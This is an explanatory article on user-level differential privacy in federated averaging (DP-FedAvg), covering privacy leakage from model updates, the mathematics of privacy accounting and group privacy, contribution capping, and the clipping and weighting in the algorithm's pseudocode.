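# User-level differential privacy in federated averaging (DP-FedAvg)

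## What do federated averaging and differential privacy each promise?

Federated averaging trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many devices or organisations. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one part of its input. DP-FedAvg combines the two to train a shared model from many participants while limiting what that model can reveal about everything any one participant holds. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), with phone keyboards in mind.

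Google's keyboard app, Gboard, suggests the next word while its user types. The model behind the suggestions learns best from what people type on their phones, which is quite unlike the text in books or Wikipedia. What people type also includes passwords, searches and private messages. Google trains Gboard's models with federated learning, the general approach that includes federated averaging. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how phones train the model together while the raw typing stays on each phone.

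A *client* is a participant that holds its own data, here a phone. The *user* is the person who uses the phone. A *record* is one training example, here a typed word and the words before it.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the algorithm. A server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers, the weights w. In each round the server picks a random group of clients, the cohort, and sends them w. Each client trains its own copy by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its records, computes the gradient (which shows how to shift the weights so as to predict those records better), shifts them a little, and moves on to the next batch. After one or more passes over its data, client k has new weights w_k. It returns the change, Δ_k = w_k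 − w, and the server adds the average change to the model:

w_new = w + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

Here n_k is the number of records on client k and n is the total across the cohort, so a phone with more text gets more weight. In the original pseudocode, the clients return w_k itself and the server averages those values. The result is identical because every client starts from the same w.

The several local steps reduce communication. Phones have slow uplinks and tend to join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, so communication limits training far more than computation on the phone does. McMahan and colleagues tested this on 10 million public posts from a social network, grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients, with 200 clients in each round. Federated averaging took 35 rounds to train a next-word model that got 10.5% of words right, compared with 820 rounds when each client computed just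 one gradient per round.

Federated averaging makes only a narrow privacy guarantee. The server never collects the typed text. It receives only an update for improving the model, which it can discard after use. The 2016 paper claimed little more. It acknowledged that clients must still place some trust in the server, and noted in a footnote that with certain simple models, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user typed.

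### What the updates and the model still reveal

The footnote's concern applied to a real product. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) took the next-word model from the Gboard app and computed the update a single phone would send, using a collection of American text messages in place of private typing. They recovered the words from that update with high accuracy, and often the sentences too.

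Averaging over many clients makes this harder but does not rule it out. Every client receives the model before and after a round and can compute the average update from the difference. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) used this access to attack as an ordinary participant. Their program generates likely sentences, checks each one against the average update, subtracts the contribution of each confirmed sentence, and repeats the process on what remains. Against four other clients with 32 short film-review sentences each, it recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word.

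The attack works fully on only one family of language-model designs, and recovery falls towards zero as the amount of text in the average grows relative to the model's width, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a cohort of thousands of phones. Shrikanth and colleagues also tested defences. Clipping the gradients, which means scaling down any that exceed a fixed length, left recovery at 100 sentences, but adding random noise cut it to zero at every noise level they tried.

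The finished model can also leak training data, even if nobody ever sees an update. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence with a made-up social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small text-prediction model on the result. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. The model was far too small to store all its training text, and memorisation began well before overtraining. Common remedies such as stopping training early did not prevent it. Only differentially private training did, though it made the model somewhat less accurate.

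That model learned from data in one place, and the evidence is mixed on whether federated training memorises less. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, prompted models with the openings of training texts and counted how often the output matched or closely paraphrased some client's text. On a dialogue task, the rate was 3.99% after federated averaging and 3.42% after central training; on summarisation, the rates were 0.43% and 0.56% respectively. A preliminary test in *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) measured only verbatim copying and found less of it after federated training than after central training, but more than in a model with no fine-tuning. Udsa's experiments had only three clients, so they are weak evidence about a keyboard with millions. But neither study supports the idea that keeping data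 on the device stops a model from memorising it.

### The definition

Differential privacy puts its limit on the output. The definition concerns a *mechanism* M, meaning any procedure with randomness in it that turns a dataset into an output; a training run that produces a model is one. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of adjacent datasets d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

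Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, if two datasets are identical except that one includes a protected unit and the other doesn't, the probability of the output having any given property with the unit present is at most e^ε times its probability with the unit absent, plus δ. The same bound holds with the two datasets swapped.

Suppose a trained keyboard model would show some telltale feature with probability 1% without Ana's data. With epsilon at 1 and a negligible delta, her data can raise that probability to at most about 2.7% or lower it to no less than about 0.37%. Someone who finds the feature therefore learns little about whether Ana took part, and outside knowledge about her does not weaken the bound. A smaller epsilon means stronger protection, but if epsilon and delta are both zero, the output doesn't depend on the data at all, so the model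 is useless.

Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be small. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML* that, in the worst case, a mechanism could expose each protected unit outright with probability δ and still meet the definition. Over n units, the expected number of exposures would be δn, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. With the mechanisms people use in practice, however, when the bound for one epsilon fails, a somewhat looser one still holds.

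Differential privacy also guarantees less than the everyday word "privacy" suggests. A keyboard model may still learn from everyone's typing that "you" often follows "thank", as it is meant to. Ponomareva and colleagues describe differential privacy as a standard of anonymisation, separate from consent, transparency, and limits on who may see raw data. Federated averaging helps limit who sees raw data, so the two techniques complement each other.

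### Adding noise, and adding up the loss

Suppose Google wants to count how many of 10,000 phones were used to type "earthquake" yesterday. The *sensitivity* s of a quantity is the most that one protected unit can change it. Adding or removing one phone changes this count by at most 1, so s = 1. The *Gaussian mechanism* releases the true count plus a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With σ = 10, the released count is off by about ten, which is small compared with a true count of 1,200 but enough to hide any single phone's contribution.

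A model update is a vector of many numbers. Its sensitivity is the length of the largest change that one unit can cause, and the mechanism adds independent noise to every number. Choosing enough noise requires a finite, known sensitivity. A neural network's gradient has no natural bound, so private training always imposes one by clipping.

To measure the protection, Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, defined zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which has a single parameter, rho (ρ). It bounds the *privacy loss*: the logarithm of how much more likely the observed output is under one dataset than under its neighbour. Roughly, a mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if this loss is no more spread out than a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. (Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two output distributions, a measure of how far apart they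 are, must be at most ρα for every α above 1.) For the Gaussian mechanism the bound is exact:

ρ = s² / (2σ²)

A guarantee in rho converts to epsilon for any delta one cares to choose:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The earthquake count has ρ = 1/200 = 0.005. With δ = 10⁻⁶, epsilon comes to 0.53.

Suppose Google releases such a count every day for 100 days, with the same phones taking part. *Composition* rules give the privacy guarantee for all the releases together. Basic composition adds up the epsilons and the deltas, which gives ε = 53 and δ = 10⁻⁴. This guarantee is useless because the epsilon is very large and the delta has risen to one over the number of phones. Under zCDP, the rhos add instead, and the total of ρ = 0.5 converts to ε = 5.8 at the original delta of 10⁻⁶. Both calculations are correct for the same noise, but basic composition is pessimistic because it ignores how unlikely it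 is that the noise turns out unluckily on all 100 days. A federated training run makes hundreds or thousands of noisy releases, so the choice of composition method can determine whether its privacy guarantee is meaningful.

No one can weaken a differential privacy guarantee by further work on the released numbers unless they go back to the data. Because of this property, called *post-processing*, a guarantee on noisy updates also covers any model that a server builds from them.

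Some researchers prefer Gaussian differential privacy to zCDP. It expresses protection as how hard it is to tell apart two normal distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (November 2026) proves that every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ at most √(8ρ). Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ was already known to imply zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, so the choice between the two measures affects only constants.

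### One record or one user

Everything so far depends on the meaning of "adjacent", which the definition leaves open. McMahan and colleagues made this point in their 2017 paper, where they compared the usual choice with a stricter one.

| | Sample-level | User-level |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent datasets differ by | one record | all the records of one user |
| On the keyboard | one typed word with its context | everything one person has typed |
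| What an observer can hardly tell | whether the data included that record | whether that user took part at all |

Both columns use the same inequality, with the same epsilon and delta, but the protection differs. If the earthquake question were how many *times* people typed the word, one record would change the total by 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 would still hide it. The same noise would not hide a user who typed the word fifty times and changed the total by 50.

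Sample-level privacy is also called example-level or record-level privacy. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST uses *event-level privacy* for databases that differ in one event, such as a single transaction. It takes the term from *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Where the unit is strictly the phone and not its owner, authors use the terms client-level or device-level privacy. A smaller ambiguity is that some authors compare datasets by adding or removing a unit, and others by replacing it with a different one. If each unit contributes a number between −1 and 1 to a sum, removal changes the sum by at most 1 and replacement by up to 2, so two epsilons are comparable only if both the unit and this convention match.

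Private deep learning began with protecting individual training examples. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) presented DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient, adds Gaussian noise to the sum, and tracks the total privacy loss over all steps. In the paper's experiments, adjacent datasets differed in one image and its label. Most later methods are based on DP-SGD.

A single record is a reasonable unit of privacy for a set of unrelated images, but it is too small for a keyboard, where every typed word is a record. One person may supply many thousands of records, and a sensitive phrase may recur in dozens of them. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes sample-level privacy as suitable for a few institutions with large datasets, such as hospitals training on medical images, but insufficient for Google's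 keyboard. A sample-level guarantee does give some protection to a user's whole history, through a property known as group privacy, but this protection weakens as the user's number of records grows.

### Who is looking

A privacy guarantee must also specify an observer, and one possible observer is anyone who holds the finished model. For a keyboard, that can be anyone with the app, as Suliman and Leith showed by extracting the model from it. Abadi and colleagues assumed that this observer knows the training procedure, has all the weights, and may even control the rest of the training data. The usual analysis goes further and treats the whole sequence of noisy updates as the output, so the same bound limits what a participating client can learn by keeping the model from every round.

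In plain federated averaging, the server receives each client's update individually, before averaging. If the server also adds the noise, it already has the individual updates that the noise is meant to hide, so the guarantee protects users from everyone except the server. Ponomareva's guide calls this the central setting, and it requires trust in whoever runs the server.

Clients could instead add all the noise themselves before sending their updates, which is called *local* differential privacy. This makes the model much less accurate, because each update must be noisy enough to be uninformative on its own. Suliman and Leith found that noise gave little defence against their attack until there was enough of it to degrade the model substantially. As a compromise, each client can add a small share of the noise, while a cryptographic protocol (secure aggregation) or special hardware lets the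 server see only the sum of the updates. Ponomareva and colleagues say that each of n clients typically adds 1/√n of the local amount, so with 10,000 phones, each adds noise a hundredth as large. The developers of two keyboards could therefore report the same epsilon even if one server can read every phone's update and the other sees only a noisy total.

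## How much protection does a sample-level guarantee leave a client with many records?

McMahan and colleagues considered using group privacy to derive user-level protection from a sample-level guarantee for keyboard users with thousands of records each, but dismissed it in a footnote because of its "prohibitive privacy cost". Part of that privacy loss is unavoidable, but careless accounting adds to it.

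### Changing one record at a time

The standard tool is the *group-privacy lemma*, which Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *ULDP-FL*, give in the following form. If a mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for one record, then for datasets that differ in up to k records it satisfies the same definition with parameters

(kε, k e^((k−1)ε) δ)

The proof changes one record at a time. Let d₀ be the dataset without Ana's k records, d₁ the dataset with the first of them added, and so on up to d_k, which has them all. Each dataset differs from the next by one record, so the sample-level guarantee applies at every step:

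Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d₁) ∈ S] + δ

Applying the guarantee again to the probability on the right gives

Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(d₂) ∈ S] + e^ε δ + δ

and after k steps

Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(d_k) ∈ S] + δ (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Each of the k terms in the bracket is at most e^((k−1)ε), which gives the lemma. The same steps in reverse order give the bound in the other direction.

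Epsilon grows in proportion to k, but delta grows exponentially. If ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one record, adding up the bracket exactly gives a delta of 0.013 for ten records. For fifteen, delta exceeds 1, so every mechanism satisfies the inequality. According to Bun and Steinke, group privacy becomes vacuous at around ln(1/δ)/ε records, which is just under 14 here. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, notes that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k in a slightly looser version of the lemma, but the exponential factor remains.

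The lemma covers any k records, regardless of who supplied them. Kato and colleagues point out that it therefore gives a user-level guarantee if no user has more than k records.

### One noisy release

For Gaussian noise, a direct calculation avoids the lemma. In the earlier example of counting how many times people typed "earthquake", the noise multiplier (the noise's standard deviation divided by the sensitivity) is 10, so one record has ρ = 0.005. A user who typed the word k times changes the count by k, which raises ρ to 0.005k². Bun and Steinke proved that k²ρ is a valid bound for groups of k under any ρ-zCDP mechanism and that Gaussian noise reaches it exactly, so better accounting cannot lower this ρ.

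| Times one user typed the word | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Chance that an observer guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 69% |
| 100 | 50 | 103 | over 99.9999% |

The observer in the last column knows everyone else's data and starts with even odds on whether this user's records are in the count, then uses the released number to make the best possible guess. If the user has one record, the guess is hardly better than a coin toss. If the user has a hundred, they shift the count by ten standard deviations of the noise, and the observer is wrong less than once in a million tries.

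*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the matching rule for Gaussian differential privacy, where the parameter μ becomes kμ for a user with k records. For a user with a hundred records, a μ of 0.1 becomes 10. Restoring the original protection takes k times as much noise, which for this user means a standard deviation of 1,000, almost as large as a true count of 1,200.

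Epsilon rises about elevenfold between the first two rows of the table and eighteenfold between the next two. The increase speeds up because the formula that converts rho to epsilon has one term proportional to k and another proportional to k², so growth is close to linear at first and steepens once rho is large.

All of this assumes that the k records push the result in the same direction, as they always do in a count. In training, the gradients from one client's records can point in different directions and partly cancel, making the client stand out less. But the guarantee has to hold for the worst case, and a phrase typed repeatedly comes close to it, because each repetition in a similar context produces a similar gradient.

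### How much of the loss is real?

Kato and colleagues calculated epsilon for a training run of 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 5, a probability of 0.01 that each record enters each batch, and δ = 10⁻⁵. Epsilon was 2.85 for one record, 2,100 for 32 records, and 11,400 for 64. An epsilon of 2,100 allows the probability of a training result to change by a factor with more than 900 digits depending on the client's 32 records, so the guarantee gives that client practically no protection.

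Much of that increase comes from converting a guarantee for one record into a guarantee for many. Kato and colleagues tried two methods, the lemma above and a conversion based on Rényi divergence, the measure behind zCDP. In the second, each doubling of the group triples the bound on the divergence and halves the order α at which the bound holds. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, calculate that the tripling alone makes the bound grow roughly as k^1.58 for a group of k records. The rule also works only for powers of two, so a client with 33 records has to be treated as if it had 64. The two methods gave epsilons within a factor of about three for small groups, but the lemma's results jumped for large ones, which Kato and colleagues attribute to numerical instability in their procedure.

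The earthquake count shows one possible source of this instability. Delta grows so much when the lemma is applied that reaching δ = 10⁻⁶ for a hundred records requires a one-record guarantee with a delta of about 10⁻⁹⁷. The lemma then gives an epsilon of about 212, twice the 103 calculated directly for the same noise. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, found the same problem in the TensorFlow Privacy library. For a run of 2,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 1, the library returned an infinite epsilon for any group of nine or more.

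Ganesh's own method starts from the number of a client's records that enter a batch. If each of the client's k records enters independently with probability q, this number follows a Binomial(k, q) distribution. With 32 records and q = 0.01, the client contributes nothing to 72% of batches and a single record to another 23%. The chance that all 32 enter is 10⁻⁶⁴. Generic conversions don't use this distribution, as Jiang and colleagues also observed, because they treat the one-record mechanism as a black box and scale up its final guarantee.

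In Ganesh's analysis, the observer sees one number at each training step and has to tell which of two distributions it came from. One is a normal distribution centred on zero. The other is a normal distribution with the same spread, whose centre is drawn afresh each step from Binomial(k, q), in units of the clip norm. Ganesh proved that repeating this test once per training step reveals at least as much as the real training run, so a privacy accountant can compute epsilon from the test alone. The bound is tight because the test and the training run reveal exactly the same amount when all the client's records have the same gradient at the full clip norm and everyone else's gradient is zero. A better bound would need extra assumptions about the model or the data, or an observer who doesn't see every intermediate model.

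Ganesh tried the method on a common benchmark setting with 50,000 training images, 100 steps per pass and 20 passes. Epsilon stayed close to k times its one-record value, even when it was around 50, while the lemma's figure grew exponentially. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) also reports near-linear growth for groups of up to ten records.

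Even linear growth would leave the client with little protection in the run that Kato and colleagues analysed, since it would raise epsilon from 2.85 to about 91 for 32 records. Ganesh treats k times the one-record value as a lower bound, and a rough estimate is higher. On average, 0.32 of the client's records enter each batch. Treating that as a constant shift against noise of 5 gives ρ = 0.32²/(2 × 5²) ≈ 0.002 per step, or about 205 over 100,000 steps, which converts to an epsilon of about 300. Growth is no longer near-linear at that size because the k² term dominates. By this estimate, loose conversion inflated the published 2,100 about sevenfold, but the client's extra records account for a hundredfold increase that would remain even with better accounting.

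### Sampling records and sampling clients

Ganesh's result depends on drawing records independently, which spreads a client's records thinly over many batches. If all the records of the user with a hundred records fall in one noisy release, epsilon is 103. Spreading them over a hundred releases, one in each, lowers epsilon to 5.8, the same as for the hundred daily counts.

van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping*, proved a bound of this kind, in which rho grows with k and not with k², for a form of training that shuffles the records and clips each batch as a whole. They added a disclaimer that the result doesn't improve on existing guarantees. Their proof allows for a more powerful observer than usual and so gives up much of the protection that random sampling provides.

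When federated averaging selects a client for a round, all k of the client's records enter together. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, note that a federated system can only query users, whereas a data centre can also select individual examples. If each client joins a round with probability q and the algorithm limits only the effect of each record, the sensitivity to a client's data is k with probability q and zero otherwise.

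A client with k records contributes an average of qk records per round whether the server samples records or clients at rate q, but the risk is different. Suppose a client has 100 records, the sampling rate is 0.01 and the noise multiplier is 10. When the server samples records, a batch typically includes about one of the client's records, which shifts the sum by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Fewer than one batch in a thousand includes more than five. When the server samples clients, this client contributes nothing in 99 rounds out of 100 on average, but in the remaining round it can shift the sum by ten standard deviations. An observer who knows the other clients' data can detect such a shift from that round alone.

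Charles and colleagues attribute the difference to convexity. Privacy loss grows more than proportionally with sensitivity, so rare large contributions cause more privacy loss than frequent small ones with the same average. They conjecture that when all of a client's records push the model in the same direction, sampling records never needs more noise than sampling clients to give the same user-level guarantee. They prove only a weaker version, which uses Rényi divergence of whole-number orders and covers one direction of the comparison.

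Yet client sampling produced better models in most of their experiments. They fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, and separately on news articles grouped by website. With equal computation and equal epsilon, client sampling did at least as well as record sampling in every Stack Overflow setting. It also did better in many of the news settings, especially those with a large amount of computation.

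This doesn't contradict the convexity argument, because their client-sampling algorithm clips each client's averaged gradient as a single unit, so the sensitivity no longer grows with the number of records. When a client's records are varied, their gradients partly cancel, so the average can be up to √k times shorter than the individual gradients and needs less noise. Client sampling is best avoided when the only limit is on each record.

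### What one record's guarantee still covers

If each patient in a dataset contributes only one scan, a sample-level guarantee gives that patient user-level protection at the stated epsilon.

Even a secret typed once on a keyboard may span several records. If each typed word is a record, a six-word sentence produces six records, and each word also serves as context for the words after it. At the noise level of the earthquake count, epsilon is 3.3 for six records that shift the result in the same direction, compared with 0.53 for one record.

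The protection also differs between clients, even though a sample-level guarantee has a single epsilon for the whole dataset. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) grouped emails from the energy company Enron by sender. The median sender had 2 records in the training data and the busiest had 5,049. If each record could shift a count by 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, the median sender could shift the count by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an epsilon of about 1.1, while the busiest could shift it by about 500 standard deviations.

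Some facts about a person, such as a dialect or an illness mentioned in many messages, also form patterns across records. Ganesh and Charles warn that an attacker may learn about a user from such patterns without learning about any individual example. Attacks that pool a user's records rely on these patterns.

A very large epsilon gives no useful bound on privacy loss. For a client with thousands of similar records, the sample-level guarantee therefore gives no reason to rule out that the model has memorised the client's data or that an attack will succeed, though it doesn't show that either is the case.

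### Keeping only a few records from each client

The simplest way to turn a sample-level method into a user-level one is to cap each client at k records before training. Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024) did this with advertising data in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*. Any rule for selecting a user's records works if it depends only on that user's own records. Otherwise, one person's data could affect which of another person's records enter the training set. With the cap in place, the group guarantee for k records covers every user.

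In the earthquake count, a cap of ten records per user would limit every user's epsilon to 5.8 but discard ninety of the hundred records from the user in the table's last row. On the Enron emails, the same cap discards more than 99% of what the busiest sender wrote.

Chua, Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off by fine-tuning a small language model, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, on randomly chosen emails under three caps. They set the noise using Ganesh's tight accounting and scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

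| Records kept per sender | No privacy noise | User-level ε = 8 | User-level ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.00 | 30.13 | 35.67 |
| 5 | 19.88 | 28.74 | 34.26 |
| 10 | 19.53 | 28.51 | 35.23 |

Without noise, a tighter cap only removes data, and perplexity rises from 19.53 to 23.00 as the cap falls from ten records to two. With noise, a higher cap brings in more text but requires more noise for every user, including those who sent only one email. The extra text outweighed the added noise at ε = 8, but at ε = 1 a cap of five did better than ten. Keeping each sender's longest emails instead of a random selection improved perplexity slightly, from 28.51 to 28.23 at ε = 8 with a cap of ten. On a dataset of book summaries, the selection method made little difference.

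No one has a dependable rule for setting the cap. Charles and colleagues found that the median number of records per user worked well on both of their datasets, with caps of about 128 for Stack Overflow and 16 for the news articles. They suggest estimating the median with a private algorithm, since it depends on users' data. But the Enron median is 2, and a cap of 2 did worst of the three at every privacy level in the table. Kato and colleagues call the choice an open problem because a cap high enough for the heaviest user adds excessive noise, while a low one can bias the model by dropping data from the people who contribute most.

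Capping suits a federated keyboard particularly badly. All the records a phone keeps enter a round together, so the noise has to grow in full proportion to the cap, without the reduction that Ganesh's accounting gives for record sampling. A cap of ten would leave each phone with ten typed words to train on, about one sentence. Kato and colleagues used capping only as a baseline, and their own method bounded each user's total contribution directly.

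## How does DP-FedAvg protect everything a client holds?

DP-FedAvg caps how far each phone can move the shared model, however many records the phone trains on, and adds enough noise to hide the largest move allowed. McMahan and colleagues adapted it from plain federated averaging by making four changes. The server selects clients by independent coin flips, every client's update has a maximum length, the server averages the updates by a formula with a known sensitivity, and it adds Gaussian noise to the average. *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, still describes DP-FedAvg as the de facto algorithm for private federated learning.

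### The algorithm

In the pseudocode, θ is the model's weights, and w_k is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much client k counts in the average. W is the sum of w_k over all clients, and S is the clip norm.

```
SERVER
  choose q, S, z; start from some model θ
  in every round:
    1  select each client independently with probability q
    2  send θ to the selected clients
    3  collect their clipped changes Δ_k
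    4  total   = sum of w_k · Δ_k over the selected clients
    5  average = total / (q · W)
    6  noise   = one Gaussian draw per model weight,
                 standard deviation z · S / (q · W)
    7  θ = θ + average + noise

CLIENT k
    a  θ_k = θ
    b  for each batch of its own records, for one or more passes:
           θ_k = θ_k − (learning rate) · (gradient on the batch)
    c  Δ_k = θ_k − θ
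    d  Δ_k = Δ_k · min(1, S / length of Δ_k)
    e  return Δ_k
```

McMahan and colleagues ran DP-FedAvg on public posts by 763,430 Reddit users, keeping exactly 1,600 words from each. If q is 1,250/763,430, each client has about a 1 in 611 chance of joining a given round (line 1). The expected cohort is 1,250 clients, but the actual number varies between rounds with a standard deviation of about 35. Plain federated averaging takes the same number of clients every round. DP-FedAvg includes each client independently at random because this makes the privacy loss over many rounds much smaller and easier to compute.

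Lines a to c are ordinary local training. In the Reddit experiments, each client made one pass over its text in 20 small batches. Line d clips the change to at most length S. If S is 15 and the change has length 30, the client halves every number in it, which keeps the direction. A change shorter than 15 stays as it is.

The original pseudocode clips the accumulated change after each local batch, so the client's copy always stays within distance S of the model it received. Later versions, such as the one in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), clip once at the end of local training. In both cases the update sent from the phone has length at most S, which is the only bound the privacy proof requires.

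### Why the clip comes after all the training

Take one client with 10 records and another with 10,000, and give them equal weight. Each can move the total in line 4 by at most S. The noise in the total has standard deviation zS, so by the formula for Gaussian noise, a client whom the observer knows to be in the cohort has

ρ = S² / (2z²S²) = 1 / (2z²)

for that round. Unlike in the earthquake count, the number of records has dropped out: for z = 1, ρ is 0.5 however much the client has typed. The bound also doesn't care how the client arrived at its change. More passes, a higher learning rate or a phone full of one repeated sentence may produce a longer change before clipping, but not after.

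If the phone instead clips and noises each gradient during local training, as DP-SGD does for individual records, the guarantee is only sample-level and doesn't cover the client as a whole. Treat each ten-word stretch of a Reddit client's text as one record, which gives 160 records in 20 batches of eight. The phone clips each record's gradient to length C and adds noise with standard deviation C to each batch's sum, so one record can shift its batch's sum by at most one standard deviation of the noise. But if all 160 gradients point the same way, they shift the total by up to 160C, while the total noise has a standard deviation of only √20 · C, or about 4.5C. The client's data can therefore shift the result by about 36 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues add that noise at every local step seems unnecessary, since the intermediate steps never leave the phone, and that it significantly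 degrades the model.

Methods that protect individual records, rather than everything a client holds, are still described as "differentially private federated learning." *PAC-DP* (2026) uses that label and tailors clipping to each client, but it accounts for privacy per record. A reader has to check each paper for its unit of privacy, because the words "federated" and "private" in a title don't specify it.

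Clipping the trained model itself, as some earlier methods did, wouldn't work as well. A model's weight vector usually has a much larger norm than one round's change to it, so the clip norm and the noise would both have to be larger. Zhang and colleagues also give a small example where the method can't reach the right answer. Three clients train a model that is a single number, with a clip norm of 1. The best value is −0.5 for two clients and 8 for the third, so the mean, 2.33, minimizes the total squared error. If every client clips its model to the range from −1 to 1, the average can't exceed 1. If clients clip their changes instead, the model can move any distance over enough rounds.

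Clipping and adding noise work the same way for records and for clients. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes a single procedure that clips vectors, sums them and adds noise, whether each vector is the gradient on one example or one user's whole update. In federated learning, the data is already grouped by client. In a data centre, engineers have to group it themselves. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), they must carry user identifiers through the data pipeline, build batches user by user and rewrite the clipping step, and none of the well-known libraries for private training offered this ready-made.

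### Weights, and what to divide by

The weights n_k of plain federated averaging would undo the clip, since a phone with 10,000 records would multiply its clipped change by 10,000. DP-FedAvg therefore uses

w_k = min(n_k / ŵ, 1)

where ŵ is a cap that the operator chooses. With ŵ = 1,000, a client with 10 records gets weight 0.01, and clients with 1,000 or 10,000 records both get weight 1. The small client can then move the total by only 0.01 · S, although the noise is large enough to hide S. McMahan and colleagues left it to future work to design a clip that takes the weights into account. In their Reddit experiments the question didn't arise, because everyone had the same amount of text and a weight of 1.

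The true weighted average of a cohort C is the total, Σ w_k Δ_k, divided by the cohort's weight, Σ w_k, so the divisor depends on who is in the cohort. If Ana is the only client in a round, the average is her change alone, which can have a length of up to S. If she joins 1,249 others, the average mostly reflects their changes. Noise just large enough to hide her in the second case is far too small in the first, and noise scaled to the actual cohort would reveal the cohort's size.

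McMahan and colleagues propose two replacements whose sensitivity has a fixed bound:

- fixed denominator: f(C) = Σ w_k Δ_k / (qW)
- clipped denominator: g(C) = Σ w_k Δ_k / max(qW_min, Σ w_k)

The first estimator divides by the weight the server expects in a round. The second divides by the actual weight, or by a floor the operator sets in advance, qW_min, if the actual weight is lower.

With the fixed denominator qW, adding Ana to the cohort changes f by at most S/(qW). Her update adds w_A Δ_A to the numerator. Clipping limits the length of Δ_A to S, and w_A is at most 1, so the numerator moves by at most S while the denominator stays the same.

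**Bound for the clipped denominator: 2S/(qW_min).** Write N and D for the numerator and denominator without Ana, and N′ and D′ for the same quantities with Ana. Since N′ = N + w_A Δ_A,

N′/D′ − N/D = w_A Δ_A / D′ − (N/D) · (D′ − D)/D′

The first term on the right has length at most S/(qW_min), because D′ is at least qW_min. In the second term, N/D is a weighted average of clipped changes, or shorter than that average if the floor applies, so its length is at most S. Ana raises the denominator by at most her weight, so D′ − D is at most 1. The second term therefore also has length at most S/(qW_min), and the sum of the two terms has length at most 2S/(qW_min).

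Ana's arrival can move the average by 2S/(D + 1) if everyone else's changes point one way and hers points the opposite way, all at full length. The factor of 2 arises because she adds her own change and also shrinks everyone else's share.

The paper's lemma assumes only that w_k Δ_k has length at most S, which is slightly too weak for the second bound. A client with weight 0.01 and a change of length 100S would satisfy the assumption, and an average over such clients could have length 100S. The algorithm is still safe because it clips Δ_k itself. Ana's protection depends only on her own clip when the denominator is fixed, but on everyone's when the denominator is clipped, because her presence then rescales whatever the others sent. If a faulty phone sent a single enormous unclipped change, that rescaling would be visible.

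With a fixed denominator, the size of the step varies with the number of clients in the cohort. If 110 clients take part when 100 were expected, the step is about 10% too long. The step is still right on average, and in tests without noise McMahan and colleagues saw no significant difference in learning speed among the two formulas and the true average. They used the fixed denominator from then on because it needs half as much noise when W_min equals W. The centralised training code behind *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) likewise divides by the expected batch size when it samples records at random.

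The proof treats W as a constant, but the pseudocode computes it by adding up the weights of all clients in the private dataset, so adding Ana changes W too. The change is small (about one part in 763,430 with 763,430 equally weighted clients), and the operator can avoid it by setting W to any public number. Noise with standard deviation zS already protects the total, and dividing a protected total by a public constant is post-processing. A wrong guess for W only makes the steps too long or too short. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) simplifies this further by giving all clients equal weight, so the server needs only the expected number of clients.

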